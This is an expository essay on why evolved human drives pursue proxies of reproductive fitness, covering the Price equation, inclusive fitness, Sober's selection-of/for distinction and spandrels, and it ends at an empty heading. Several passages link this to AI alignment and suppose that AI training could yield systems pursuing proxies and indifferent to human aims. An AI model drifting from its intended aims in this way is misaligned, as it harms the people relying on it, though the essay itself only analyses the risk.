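# Why human drives do not preserve natural selection's fitness criterion, and when proxies drift from their target

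## Fitness, drives and the claim that they have separated

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited traits become more common over generations because the creatures that have them leave more descendants. It shaped humans, like all living things, by a single standard, reproduction. People mostly want other things, such as food, sex, status, company and beauty. Many want children, fewer want as many as they could have, and hardly anyone wants copies of their own genes as such. Some biologists and psychologists, and more recently people who study the risks of artificial intelligence, think a process like natural selection should be expected to produce this gap between its standard and what people want, and that the gap can widen when living conditions change.

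### The terms, with hunger as the example

Suppose that in some ancestral population a few individuals got hungry well before their reserves ran out, while others felt hunger late and faintly. If the difference was partly inherited, and if early hunger led individuals to look for food sooner, live longer and raise more young, then early hunger spread. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argued that a difference in reproduction counts as selection only if a difference in design causes it. If the early-hungry families merely happened to live on the side of the valley that never flooded, their numbers would also grow, but not because of selection for early hunger.

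*Fitness* is expected reproductive success, counted as a trait's or gene's contribution to later generations. It is an average over all individuals with a given design, so one individual's luck doesn't affect it. If lightning kills a fifteen-year-old with an excellent appetite, that person leaves no children, but the fitness of that kind of appetite does not change. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that even with luck set aside, a whole person has no single fitness. Sexual reproduction splits the genome into sets of genes that are passed on by different routes, some only through mothers, and what spreads one set best may not spread another. Strictly speaking, fitness is a property of a gene or an inherited design, not of a particular person.

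*Inclusive fitness*, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964, also counts an individual's effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. For example, a gene might incline people to give food to a full sister in a famine. If the gift lowers the giver's expected number of children by 0.2 and raises the sister's by 0.6, the sister's gain counts as 0.3, because relatedness between full siblings is one half. This is more than the giver's loss of 0.2, so the gene spreads even though the giver ends up hungrier and with fewer children.

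The *criterion* of a selection process, whether natural selection or another, is the quantity by which it keeps or discards candidates. For natural selection, the criterion is fitness. A *drive*, such as hunger, is an evolved disposition to want or avoid something for its own sake. A *proxy* is something that correlated with the criterion under the conditions of selection and that a creature pursues, or a person measures, in place of the criterion. For example, hunger leads people to pursue sweet, fatty food, which is a proxy for fitness.

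Drives have to track proxies because an organism can't sense fitness directly. The tongue, for example, can detect sugar but not whether eating it will lead to more descendants, which depends on the future and on other people. Symons makes the same point about sexual attraction, arguing that selection cannot have built a detector for a woman's age itself, only for visible features that reliably went along with age.

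A proxy didn't need to be right every time, either. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, spell out the condition: a trait has to pay on balance, with the frequency of benefit times its size outweighing the frequency of harm times its cost. Say that eating the sweetest thing in reach did good on a share *p* of occasions, with average gain *b*, and did harm on the rest, with average cost *c*. Compared with indifference to sweetness, the taste pays when

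*p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *c*.

With *p* = 0.9, *b* = 1 and *c* = 5, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.5. So a taste still spreads if it does harm one time in ten, even when that harm is five times as large as the usual benefit. Proxy and fitness have diverged in single cases from the start, and the claim about modern life is that they now diverge on average.

The average is over the *ancestral environment*, the range of past conditions in which selection shaped the trait. Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical composite of every past condition that bore on the trait, weighted by how often it occurred and how much it mattered for fitness. It is therefore not a place, such as the African savannah, and it differs from trait to trait. The ancestral environment for language is fairly recent, while the one for hunger goes back long before there were people.

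### Why a trait was kept, and what the creature wants

Hunger has two correct explanations, one historical and one psychological. The historical one is that ancestors who got hungry at the right time left more descendants than those who didn't. The psychological one is that something in a hungry person's body and brain makes food attractive, and the person wants to eat. The historical explanation doesn't involve anyone's wishes, and a person who eats out of hunger isn't trying to have more descendants.

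"Evolution wants us to reproduce" confuses natural selection with human drives. It attributes a wish to the process and then, almost unnoticed, to the people the process produced. Tooby and Cosmides think the mistake comes from a real resemblance. Some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, in that they represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until that state comes about. Hunger works at least roughly this way, since eating quiets it. Natural selection also runs on feedback, because designs that reproduce better become more common, but it contains no representation of a goal. Physicists can safely say that a muon "wants to decay" because nobody studies a muon's motives, but the same metaphor can mislead people who study animals, which do have motives. In a later restatement, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) call the mistake "fitness teleology", teleology being the explanation of things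 by the ends they serve, and compare it to the economist's picture of people as maximisers of utility, with inclusive fitness in place of utility.

A creature could in principle want what selection favoured, so people may still want descendants. The distinction shows only that we can't tell what a creature wants from its evolutionary history alone, and have to examine the creature.

### How the idea took shape

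The modern version starts with the American biologist George Williams and his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. In its ninth chapter, *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams laid down the rule that biologists may call an effect of a trait its function only on evidence that selection designed the trait to produce it, and not just because the effect is beneficial. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, a foreword to a new edition, recalls the example that used to mislead his Oxford students. A fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks flattens the snow, which makes each trip easier, but flattening snow is not the function of its paws.

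The rule also works in the other direction: a trait can keep its function after it has stopped doing any good. Williams has a small case of this, and it contains most of the later argument. A primitive instinct to pick the sweetest fruit used to lead people to what was ripe and nourishing; now, he remarks, it leads many of them to eat more candy than fruit. (Williams himself was not always careful with the word "goal". A few pages earlier he writes that adaptations have "only one ultimate goal", the perpetuation of the genes behind them. He plainly means function, but a reader in a hurry could take him to be describing motives.)

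Not everyone who applied Darwin to human behaviour made the distinction Williams did. In 1990, Symons collected examples of the opposing view. Robin Dunbar proposed that the variety of social strategies within a species might express one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". J. H. and S. J. Crook, who studied Tibetan marriages in which one woman has several husbands, took the central Darwinian prediction to be that people strive, consciously or not, to optimise their reproductive success. On that view, researchers should study behaviour by counting the children it leads to.

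Cosmides and Tooby had objected in 1987 that this leaves out the mechanisms through which selection shapes behaviour. Selection builds the mechanisms and they produce behaviour, just as selection gave people the teeth, saliva and acid stomach that digest food. At best, behaviour "correlates to some degree" with fitness, whereas the mechanism predicts behaviour exactly. Symons agreed, and concluded that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it does anyone any good today. By 1990 Tooby and Cosmides were writing that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits".

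The famous wording came two years later, in their chapter *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An *adaptation-executer* runs mechanisms that served fitness in the past, without computing or seeking fitness. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some evolved mechanisms probably do seek goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but they deny that any of them has fitness as its goal. They give the example of a woman salting her eggs. Some evolutionists would ask how the salt is raising her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what sort of salt preference people have, and how it fit the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages.

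Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the phrase as the title of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (now on the site Read the Sequences), which did much to spread the idea beyond evolutionary psychology. He compares a taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of turning screws was only ever in its designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer, and exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* offers something close to a test of the idea. If taste buds tracked fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, but they don't.

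Yudkowsky overstates the case in places. He writes that nobody whose deliberate goal was inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless starving, but one cookie would barely affect fitness, and refusing it might offend whoever offered it. He also argues that eating chocolate leads to weight gain, then fewer dates, then fewer children, but gives no figures for any of these steps.

The idea has since become standard in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. *Adaptation Executors*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum, where researchers in the field publish, opens with the 1992 quotation. The idea appeals to the field because humans are a real example of the mismatch: natural selection favored fitness but produced minds that want other things.

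### The argument in six steps

1. Selection acts on results, in past environments. A kind of hunger spread or died out according to the descendants it led to under the conditions of the time. What it was like from the inside counted only through those results.
2. Many inner motives would have given the same results there. A liking for sweet things, a wish to stay strong, and a wish for descendants combined with a sound knowledge of nutrition would all send a person up the same fruit tree.
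3. The motives that selection in fact found were proxies. People like sweet things, and they liked them long before anyone knew what a calorie was.
4. Conditions changed. Sugar used to be scarce and came mostly in fruit. Now it is cheap and comes in nearly everything.
5. Pursuit of the proxies now departs from fitness. People who follow their appetites no longer do, on average, what would leave the most descendants.
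6. The same holds for other optimisers of this kind. An *optimiser* is any process that searches among candidates and keeps those that score higher on some criterion. If it judges them only by results, in one range of conditions, it may turn out things that pursue proxies and that part from the criterion elsewhere. The training of AI systems is the case most people have in mind.

The steps are not equally secure and can fail separately, so each is tested on its own later in the report. Step 2 is only the claim that several motives were available. Step 3 is a factual claim about human psychology, namely which of those motives people have. Steps 1 to 4 could all be true and step 5 false if conditions changed without breaking the old correlations.

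In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), the biologist Richard Alexander came close to that last position. He accepted that people may pursue only distant correlates of reproductive success, such as reputation, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with the means to reproduce. He also accepted that they may sincerely deny caring about reproduction. But he thought people might still unconsciously weigh costs and benefits in what amount to reproductive terms, which casts doubt on step 3. He also argued that other people were the main environment that shaped the human mind, and that this environment has therefore changed less since the Pleistocene than examples like supermarkets suggest. This challenges step 4, more strongly for status than for hunger. Even on the other side, there was some caution about step 5. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people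 cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, given how much the population has grown.

Steps 1 and 6 are the most disputed. Step 6 doesn't follow from the first five, which describe one process and, in effect, one species. Whether it holds depends on what other optimisers share with natural selection, and mostly on how "of this kind" is interpreted.

The problem with step 1 is the word "criterion". Williams held that selection keeps a gene only for its average effectiveness at getting itself into later generations. But the Price equation, the standard mathematics of selection, contains no target, only a measure of how far a trait and the number of offspring vary together. Perhaps fitness is a summary of what happened, and human drives never had a target to depart from. Symons objected to calling maladaptive behaviour "off track" on similar grounds. He argued that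 there is no track, since fitness maximising exists "neither in the design nor in the designer". Tooby and Cosmides, his close allies, used "off track" in the same journal that year, though they put it in quotation marks.

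## How selection works through correlation, and whether fitness is its target

The arithmetic of selection helps in judging Symons's remark that behaviour has no track to leave. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the exact change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. It uses only who the parents were, a number for each parent's trait, how many offspring each parent had, and the same trait measured in the offspring, with no information about what anyone wanted.

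### The Price equation

Write *z* for the trait and *w* for the number of offspring, with a bar over a letter for the population average. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the usual form:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* · Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The left side is the change in the average trait. The first term on the right is the part due to selection. *Covariance*, written Cov, measures how far two quantities vary together across a population. Here it equals the average of each individual's *w* times its *z*, minus the average *w* times the average *z*. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer.

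The second term describes transmission. Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Frank insists that this term covers everything apart from selection, including mutation, imperfect inheritance and new food sources that change how the offspring turn out. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) points out that each parent's contribution to the term depends on its fitness, so a parent's difference from its offspring matters little if it has very few of them.

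To derive this, let *q* be the share of parents of a given type, and *q*′ the share of the next generation that descends from them. The change in the average is then Σ*q*′*z*′ − Σ*qz*. Adding and subtracting Σ*q*′*z* splits this into Σ(*q*′ − *q*)*z*, the change due to some types leaving more descendants than others, and Σ*q*′(*z*′ − *z*), the change due to descendants differing from their ancestors. Since *q*′ = *q* · *w*/*w̄*, these two sums are the two terms above.

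Suppose half the people in a population have a taste for sweet fruit (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). People with the taste leave 2.2 offspring on average, and people without it leave 1.8, so mean fitness is 2.0. Assume also that each child has one parent and always matches that parent's taste, which makes the transmission term zero. The average of *w* · *z* is half of 2.2, or 1.1, and the product of the averages is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the covariance is 0.1. Dividing by mean fitness gives 0.05, so the taste goes from 50% of the population to 55%. Counting the children gives the same result, since 100 parents leave 200 children, 110 of whom have a parent with the taste. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the general rule for any trait that individuals either have or lack, which is that the change in its frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness (*w* divided by its mean).

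Suppose next that one in ten children of parents with the taste fails to inherit it. Selection still adds 0.05, but the transmission term is now 0.5 × 2.2 × (−0.1) / 2.0 = −0.055, so the taste falls from 50% to 49.5% even though selection favours it.

The covariance also depends on how much the trait varies. It equals the slope of offspring number on the trait (here 0.4) times the variance of the trait (here 0.25). As the taste spreads, the variance shrinks, and once everybody has the taste the covariance is zero, even though anyone born without it would still have fewer offspring on average. Practically everyone has drives like hunger. Past covariances explain why these drives exist, but a biologist who looked only at whether people have them would find no covariance today.

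Some biologists think the equation is empty. Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank quotes, call it the equivalent of a tautology and say that it fools people into believing they have built a model. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank replies that he was, as far as he knows, the first to call it a mathematical tautology, and that he meant it as a description. The equation restates the total change in a form that separates selection from everything else. The critics are right that it can't predict what happens over many generations without further assumptions, and it doesn't explain why the taste went with more offspring. But we can still use it to determine what selection responds to. Because the equation is an identity, anything that doesn't affect its first term makes no difference to selection in any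 population.

### A rival motive with the same results

Motives make no difference to selection when they lead to the same number of offspring. Suppose planners replace half of the people who like sweet fruit, so that each group makes up a quarter of the population. Planners don't care about sweetness, and their motive is to do whatever yields descendants. They know enough about food to climb the same trees, and in this environment they also leave 2.2 offspring each.

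| Motive | Share of parents | Offspring each | Share of next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1.8 | 45% |
| Taste for sweet fruit | 25% | 2.2 | 27.5% |
| Wish for descendants | 25% | 2.2 | 27.5% |

Each of the two motives has a covariance of 0.05 with fitness, and each gains two and a half points. Apart from luck, their ratio stays at one to one however long this continues. The planners care about the quantity that determines which motives spread, but their motive gains nothing extra from this. Frank states the general principle that all combinations of traits and fitnesses with the same value for the selection term amount to the same quantity of selection.

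The tie breaks if the wish for descendants even slightly reduces the number of offspring. The wish might need extra brain tissue, which burns food, or rely on reasoning that occasionally goes wrong. If this lowers a planner's average from 2.20 offspring to 2.18, the planners' share still grows for about eighteen generations, to just under 45%, because there are still people with neither motive for them to displace. After that, planners compete mainly with the people who like fruit, and decline relative to them by about 0.9% per generation. After about 500 generations, or 12,500 years at 25 years each, fewer than one person in a hundred is a planner.

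This result assumes a fairly large population. In a small one, chance changes the shares of the two motives by more than such a slight disadvantage does. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* gives the usual rule of thumb that selection can't act on fitness effects smaller than roughly 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, generally far below the head count. An effective size of a little over a hundred is enough for selection to act on a disadvantage of 0.9%. With an effective size of 10,000, selection could in principle act on a loss of one child for every 4,500 planners.

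It's unclear whether a wish for descendants uses more energy than a taste. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* puts the adult human brain at 2% of body weight and about 20% of the body's energy use. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, a study of guppies, notes that the energy demands of a larger brain can outweigh its cognitive benefits and even favour smaller brains. But these findings are about whole brains, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure the energy a single motive uses. Planners could also have an advantage: if they gained 0.02 offspring from thinking more flexibly, they would displace the taste in about the same time. The example shows that aiming at descendants carries no advantage of its own, so the side effects of each motive decide the outcome. Whether those side effects put the planners at a disadvantage depends largely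 on what an ancestor could have known about the distant results of eating a fruit.

### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

Saying that selection favoured the taste sounds odd when it favoured the wish for descendants just as much. A distinction in the philosopher Elliott Sober's *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) helps here. There is selection *of* a trait if the trait is correlated with fitness, meaning that individuals who have it are fitter on average than those who lack it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

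*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes Sober's example of a child's toy, a cylinder with three levels separated by holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After a shake, the bottom level contains only red balls. There was selection of red balls and of small balls, but selection only for smallness, because a small green ball would have got through and a large red one wouldn't have. Some traits of living things are like the redness of the balls. For example, the heart's thumping noise came along with its pumping of blood.

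Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that if every creature that pumps blood also makes a thumping sound, the theory of natural selection can't be used to determine which trait selection favoured. With artificial selection one can ask the breeder, but natural selection has no breeder. In their replies to critics, they insisted that they had never denied that one trait causes fitness and the other doesn't, only that the theory could be used to determine which is which.

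Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that "selection for" is a causal notion, so anyone who grants the causal facts has granted facts about selection for. Biologists can discover these facts the way they discover other causes. They could muffle the heart in some animals, stop it pumping but not thumping in others, and see which animals did worse. In the laboratory they can knock out one of two genes that always occur together, then the other. Sober agrees that when two traits are perfectly correlated, selection of one is always selection of the other, but it doesn't follow that both traits caused the difference in fitness. This seems right, and it also shows that the Price equation doesn't identify which trait was the cause, since thumping and pumping have the same covariance with fitness.

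In the fruit example, there was selection for seeking ripe fruit, because doing so caused the extra offspring. There was also selection for the taste over having neither motive, since the taste caused people to eat better, and there was selection for the wish for descendants in the same sense. There was no selection for either motive over the other. Sober's definition allows for this because it compares a trait with the alternatives actually present in the population. If planners never appeared, there was no selection against them.

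Artiga discusses a puzzle from the philosophers Goode and Griffiths about whether there can be selection for fitness itself. Polar bears have coats that are both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that wasn't warm would not have spread, but a warm, light one would have, so there was selection for warmth. Applying the same test to "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" gives an absurd result. A warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not have spread, but a fitness-enhancing coat that wasn't warm would have, so there was selection for being fitness-enhancing and none for warmth. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test works only for properties at the same level of explanation, and that these two are no more in competition than "red" and "coloured". Artiga thinks their explanation fails, because nothing can be red without being coloured, while a coat can be warm without helping its owner, for example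 in a hot country.

If "being fitness-enhancing" counts as something that selection favours, then selection favoured it in every trait that spread by selection, including the bear's coat and human hunger. Nobody expects a coat to contain a representation of fitness. So whoever is right about levels, the fact that hunger spread because it raised fitness is not by itself a reason to expect a mind to contain one.

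### The objection that fitness is no target

Critics go further and say that selection never had fitness as its target. They argue that it favoured particular traits, and that the traits it favoured kept changing. This objection comes up mostly in debates about AI risk, where people often say that evolution "optimised" humans for inclusive fitness but ended up with humans who pursue other things.

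On the critics' account, it's misleading to say that selection has one target, and fitness only measures how strongly conditions favour a trait at the time. The standard example is England's peppered moths. Most were light until soot blackened some cities, where dark moths spread because birds had more trouble seeing them. When the air got cleaner, light moths took over again. In bacteria, the favoured traits can change in a repeating cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its neighbours. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. The antidote then wastes energy too, and bacteria lose it. Once none are immune, making the toxin is an advantage again.

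The fruit example can illustrate their point with numbers. Suppose a breeder who likes a sweet tooth arranges for animals with one to leave 2.2 young on average and the others 1.8. The covariance is again 0.1, and the share of animals with a sweet tooth again rises from 50% to 55%. The breeder is selecting for a sweet tooth, and the two fitness figures record how much she favours it, so it would be strange to say that she is selecting for fitness. Since the same equation applies in the wild, there seems to be no reason to describe selection there differently.

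This has some support among theorists of selection. Frank writes that "Nature does not intrinsically 'know' of fitness parameters". Biologists can calculate fitnesses afterwards, based on which ancestors left which descendants, but the population contains only births and deaths.

Selection also doesn't reliably make a population fitter on average. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) uses selfishness as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone starts with 2 offspring, selfish individuals gain half an offspring, and everyone loses an amount equal to the fraction of the population that is selfish. Selfish individuals then have half an offspring more than the others in any mixture, so selfishness spreads. But average offspring falls from 2.0 when nobody is selfish to 1.5 when everybody is.

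Gardner nevertheless defends fitness as what organisms are "for", based on Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, published in 1930. Under the theorem, the increase in average fitness from natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, which is never negative. Biologists long took this to mean that average fitness always rises, then rejected that claim when simple models showed that average fitness could fall. Price showed in 1972 that the theorem covers only the part of the change due to selection. The rest, which Fisher called the deterioration of the environment, can be negative and outweigh selection's part, as it does when the neighbours turn selfish. Gardner thinks the partial result is the interesting one because it shows that selection always pushes towards whatever is fitter at the moment.

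This is also the best answer to the moth example. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because birds caught fewer of them, and light moths later spread for the same reason. Someone who knows that colours spread by helping moths survive and reproduce can predict both changes from the colour of the walls, but someone with only a list of previously favoured colours can't. The breeder's case is different because her preference for a sweet tooth determines which animals are fit. In the wild, nothing prefers dark wings, and a colour spreads only through its effects on the moth's survival and reproduction. The Price equation has the same form in both cases because it contains covariances but doesn't represent what causes them.

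The critics are right that "fitness was the objective" is loose shorthand, and many defenders of the argument admit this. The argument needs only drives that spread because of their past results and now have different ones, and the critics tend to accept this version too. They reject the stronger claim that the human record shows minds turning away completely from what selection shaped them to do, and some of them see the failure of that claim as a reason for hope about AI. They say that if selection favoured wanting sex, wanting children and enjoying making things, people still want and enjoy all of these.

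That is probably a correct description of the drives, but it's no objection to the weaker version, in which hunger stayed the same and its results changed.

Another reply is that even if evolution has no coherent target, and there is no answer to whether it "wanted" people to have many children or many copies of their genomes, people are no more willing to serve it. They still wouldn't give up music for evolution's sake. People who make this reply worry that an AI system could find human aims just as incoherent and be just as unmoved by them. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the objection reassuring, but it doesn't refute the objection, because if evolution has no target, people can miss it only in a figurative sense.

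### Do individuals maximise inclusive fitness?

Biologists have a more exact version of this dispute, over whether the theory of selection justifies treating each animal as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness. Many who study animal behaviour do this, without supposing that animals calculate their fitness. They have made successful predictions that way, for instance about conflicts within families.

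Gardner argues that selection does target fitness, but the kind of fitness depends on whether relatives interact. If they never do, individuals look designed to maximise their own reproduction. If they do, a gene for generosity may be correlated with having many offspring even though generosity reduces the giver's own number, because generous individuals tend to have generous relatives who help them. An individual's personal fitness then depends partly on what others do for it. Inclusive fitness counts the help an individual gives and leaves out the help it receives, so it includes only the individual's own effects. Gardner concludes that selection leads individuals to appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness. He doesn't say that they succeed, and a thing can look designed for a purpose without achieving it.

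Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, put tighter conditions on the claim. They consider a population in an *uninvadable* state, where no mutant with a different trait can spread. The traits in such a population maximise a form of inclusive fitness, however strong selection is. But this form of inclusive fitness is a property of an allele, one of the alternative versions of a gene. It is an average over all the allele's carriers in all their family situations, which no individual controls because they depend on earlier generations.

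Lehmann and Rousset need two assumptions to get a quantity that each individual appears to maximise for itself. The first is that selection is weak, so that its effect on who is related to whom is small enough to ignore. The second is that the population is close to the uninvadable state, with everyone else maximising too. They think this approximation is good enough for most purposes, and compare it to Newton's mechanics, which is also an approximation and got people to the Moon.

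Their result affects how to interpret the evidence for Hamilton's rule, which generalises the sum from the famine example: selection favours helping when *rb* − *c* (relatedness times benefit, minus cost) is above zero. Bourke's 2014 review found only a weak tendency towards positive values in field studies, but Lehmann and Rousset argue that this may support the theory. In a population that has already settled, selection has used up the available gains, so the value should be near zero.

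Other biologists think the conditions can be much looser if the definition of inclusive fitness is changed. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, propose counting all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to help from relatives. If a woman raises two children by her own efforts and a third thanks to her sister, and enables her sister to raise one more, her inclusive fitness is 2 + ½ = 2.5 under Hamilton's definition and 3 + ½ = 3.5 under Fromhage and Jennions's. Textbook authors have treated the second sum as a mistake, because adding it up over both sisters counts the same help twice. Fromhage and Jennions answer that comparing what the individual achieves with what it would have achieved had it alone behaved differently avoids this problem. Organisms should then tend to have the traits that do best in that comparison. They add that inclusive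 fitness need not rise over evolutionary time, because the social and physical surroundings keep changing.

All of these definitions assume that the genes in one body mostly benefit from the same things. *Selfish genetic elements* violate this assumption. An ordinary gene has a one-half chance of getting into each child, but genes called meiotic drivers get into more than half of their carriers' offspring. A driver that got into 90% of its carrier's offspring but cut their number from 2.0 to 1.6 would leave 1.44 copies of itself, where an ordinary gene would leave 1.0. It would spread even though it reduced every carrier's number of offspring. Greenbeard genes are another kind of selfish genetic element. They give their bearers a visible mark and a tendency to help anyone else who has it, whether related or not.

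The usual answer is that genes elsewhere in the genome evolve to suppress the driver. In a body with the driver, a gene on another chromosome still gets into only half of the 1.6 offspring, so it leaves 0.8 copies. If a mutation allows it to silence the driver, it leaves 1.0. Selection therefore favours suppressors, which could arise at many more places in the genome than the driver occupies. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh called this the parliament of genes, in which the majority outvotes a minority that harms it.

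*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* summarises its researchers' own modelling and reports that the majority of genes generally wins. The researchers first modelled genes on sex chromosomes that distort the ratio of sons to daughters. They then modelled two different conflicts, one between bacterial chromosomes and plasmids (small separate loops of DNA) and one between imprinted and ordinary genes over how much to invest in helping others. The results were similar each time. These are models, and the researchers say that each real conflict depends on its own history and genetic details. A driver can also do a lot of damage before a suppressor evolves. Still, the models help explain why treating animals as maximisers has worked as well as it has.

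This matters less for human drives than one might think, because to "appear to maximise" fitness is to have traits that do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In the fruit example, the planners and the people who like sweet fruit pass this test equally well. A proof that individuals appear to maximise inclusive fitness therefore does not show whether they want descendants or fruit.

The conditions that Lehmann and Rousset set out matter more. Individuals look like maximisers when the population is near a state that no mutant could improve on. A population whose surroundings have just changed need not be near such a state. So the as-if description is least reliable just after surroundings change, which is the situation that the argument about modern life concerns.

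### What "criterion" has to mean

The argument requires only that in each past generation, apart from chance and faulty transmission, inherited variants became more common or rarer according to how they affected the number of their copies in later generations. Light wings and dark wings both fit this description, as do meiotic drivers if one counts copies of the gene rather than children. The argument doesn't require natural selection to aim at anything, average fitness to rise, or individuals to count as maximisers. The different definitions of inclusive fitness matter a good deal for the theory of helping, but they will seldom give different answers about whether a strong taste for sugar helps or harms.

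On this reading, a drive has diverged from the fitness criterion if people with more of it used to leave more descendants because of it, and now leave no more, or fewer. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between the strength of the drive and the number of offspring has shrunk or changed sign. Researchers can check this roughly for the present, though they have to account for wealth and schooling, which may correlate with the drive and also affect family size. For the past, they have to rely on inference.

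It is also a narrower claim than the common one that modern humans have escaped natural selection. A negative covariance between the drive and fitness is still selection, and the drive will slowly become weaker or rarer if it is heritable and conditions stay the same.

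## Spandrels and other traits that selection carried along

Natural selection favored hearts because they pump blood, and their thumping noise spread as a side effect. Some biologists suspect that parts of the human mind also spread as side effects of something useful, and they call such traits *spandrels*, a term from architecture. A round arch in a rectangular frame leaves a roughly triangular space on either side, called a spandrel, which builders often fill with ornament. Steadman explains in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* that some people also use the word for the four curved triangles that connect a dome to the columns below it, as in St Mark's in Venice.

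A dome set on four round arches leaves four tapering triangles between the arches. In St Mark's, mosaicists later filled each triangle with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. The evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), remark that the figures fit so well that a visitor could take them for the reason the triangles are there.

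Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists kept making the visitor's mistake by dividing an organism into traits and proposing a story about what selection built each one to do. They called this habit the adaptationist programme. They agreed that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution, but complained that biologists accepted other explanations in principle and rarely tried them, instead replacing each failed story about a trait's usefulness with another.

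One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates less each time. Barash's explanation was that a rival threatens a male's paternity only until the eggs are laid. But the males may have recognised the dummy, and Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, they saw no male attack his mate at any stage. They suggested that replacement females must be scarcer in that species, so a male who drove his mate away might not find another. Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

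### Was the spandrel a good example?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, argues that the claim about St Mark's is either false or trivial. If "spandrel" means the particular curved piece of masonry that architects call a pendentive, the claim is false because the pendentive wasn't inevitable. Builders had other ways to support a dome and picked a good one, which makes the pendentive an adaptation. If the word means whatever goes between the dome and the arches, the claim is trivial because something has to go there.

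Dennett first thought that pendentives were chosen for aesthetic reasons. Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, pointed out that they carry the dome's load to the columns, and that heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards. Dennett accepted the correction and thought it weakened Gould and Lewontin's example. Steadman adds that the alternatives Dennett had proposed, brackets and small arches across the corners, would have worked only for much smaller domes.

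Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that the by-products he and Lewontin meant were that there are four spaces and that they are roughly triangular. Both follow from the building's plan, whatever structural role the masonry plays. This reply seems good enough, though it leaves a much smaller by-product than most readers of the 1979 paper probably pictured. Steadman calls the dispute tangential to the biology, and he is surely right, since the thump of a heart is a by-product whatever the architecture of St Mark's.

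Alexander has an objection that matters more for biology. Spandrels are simple, he says, and the complicated things in St Mark's are the decorations. To find out what the decorations are for, one has to start with the decorations. Every trait of a living thing began as a modification of last year's model, so an accidental origin doesn't show that the later elaboration was accidental too. He accuses Gould and Lewontin of confusing the reasons a trait arose with the reasons selection kept and improved it. (They had accused the adaptationists of nearly the same confusion, from the other side.)

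Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed that biologists reserve "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for its present role. An *exaptation* is a feature that is useful now but arose for another use or for none. Their oldest example comes from Darwin. The unfused plates of a baby mammal's skull help its head through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have unfused plates too. This suggests that selection did not leave the plates unfused to ease birth.

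Feathers may have changed roles more than once. Gould and Vrba use, but don't vouch for, a scenario in which feathers first kept an ancestor of birds warm, then helped it trap insects, and only later made flight possible. The black heron now spreads its wings over shallow water and fishes in their shade.

Dennett has called the distinction between adaptation and exaptation trivial, because every adaptation goes back to a structure that once had a different use or none. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, concede that the distinction may be a matter of degree but would keep it. Feathers, for example, have features that hold in heat but don't help with flight, so flight alone can't explain them.

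### How selection on one trait changes another

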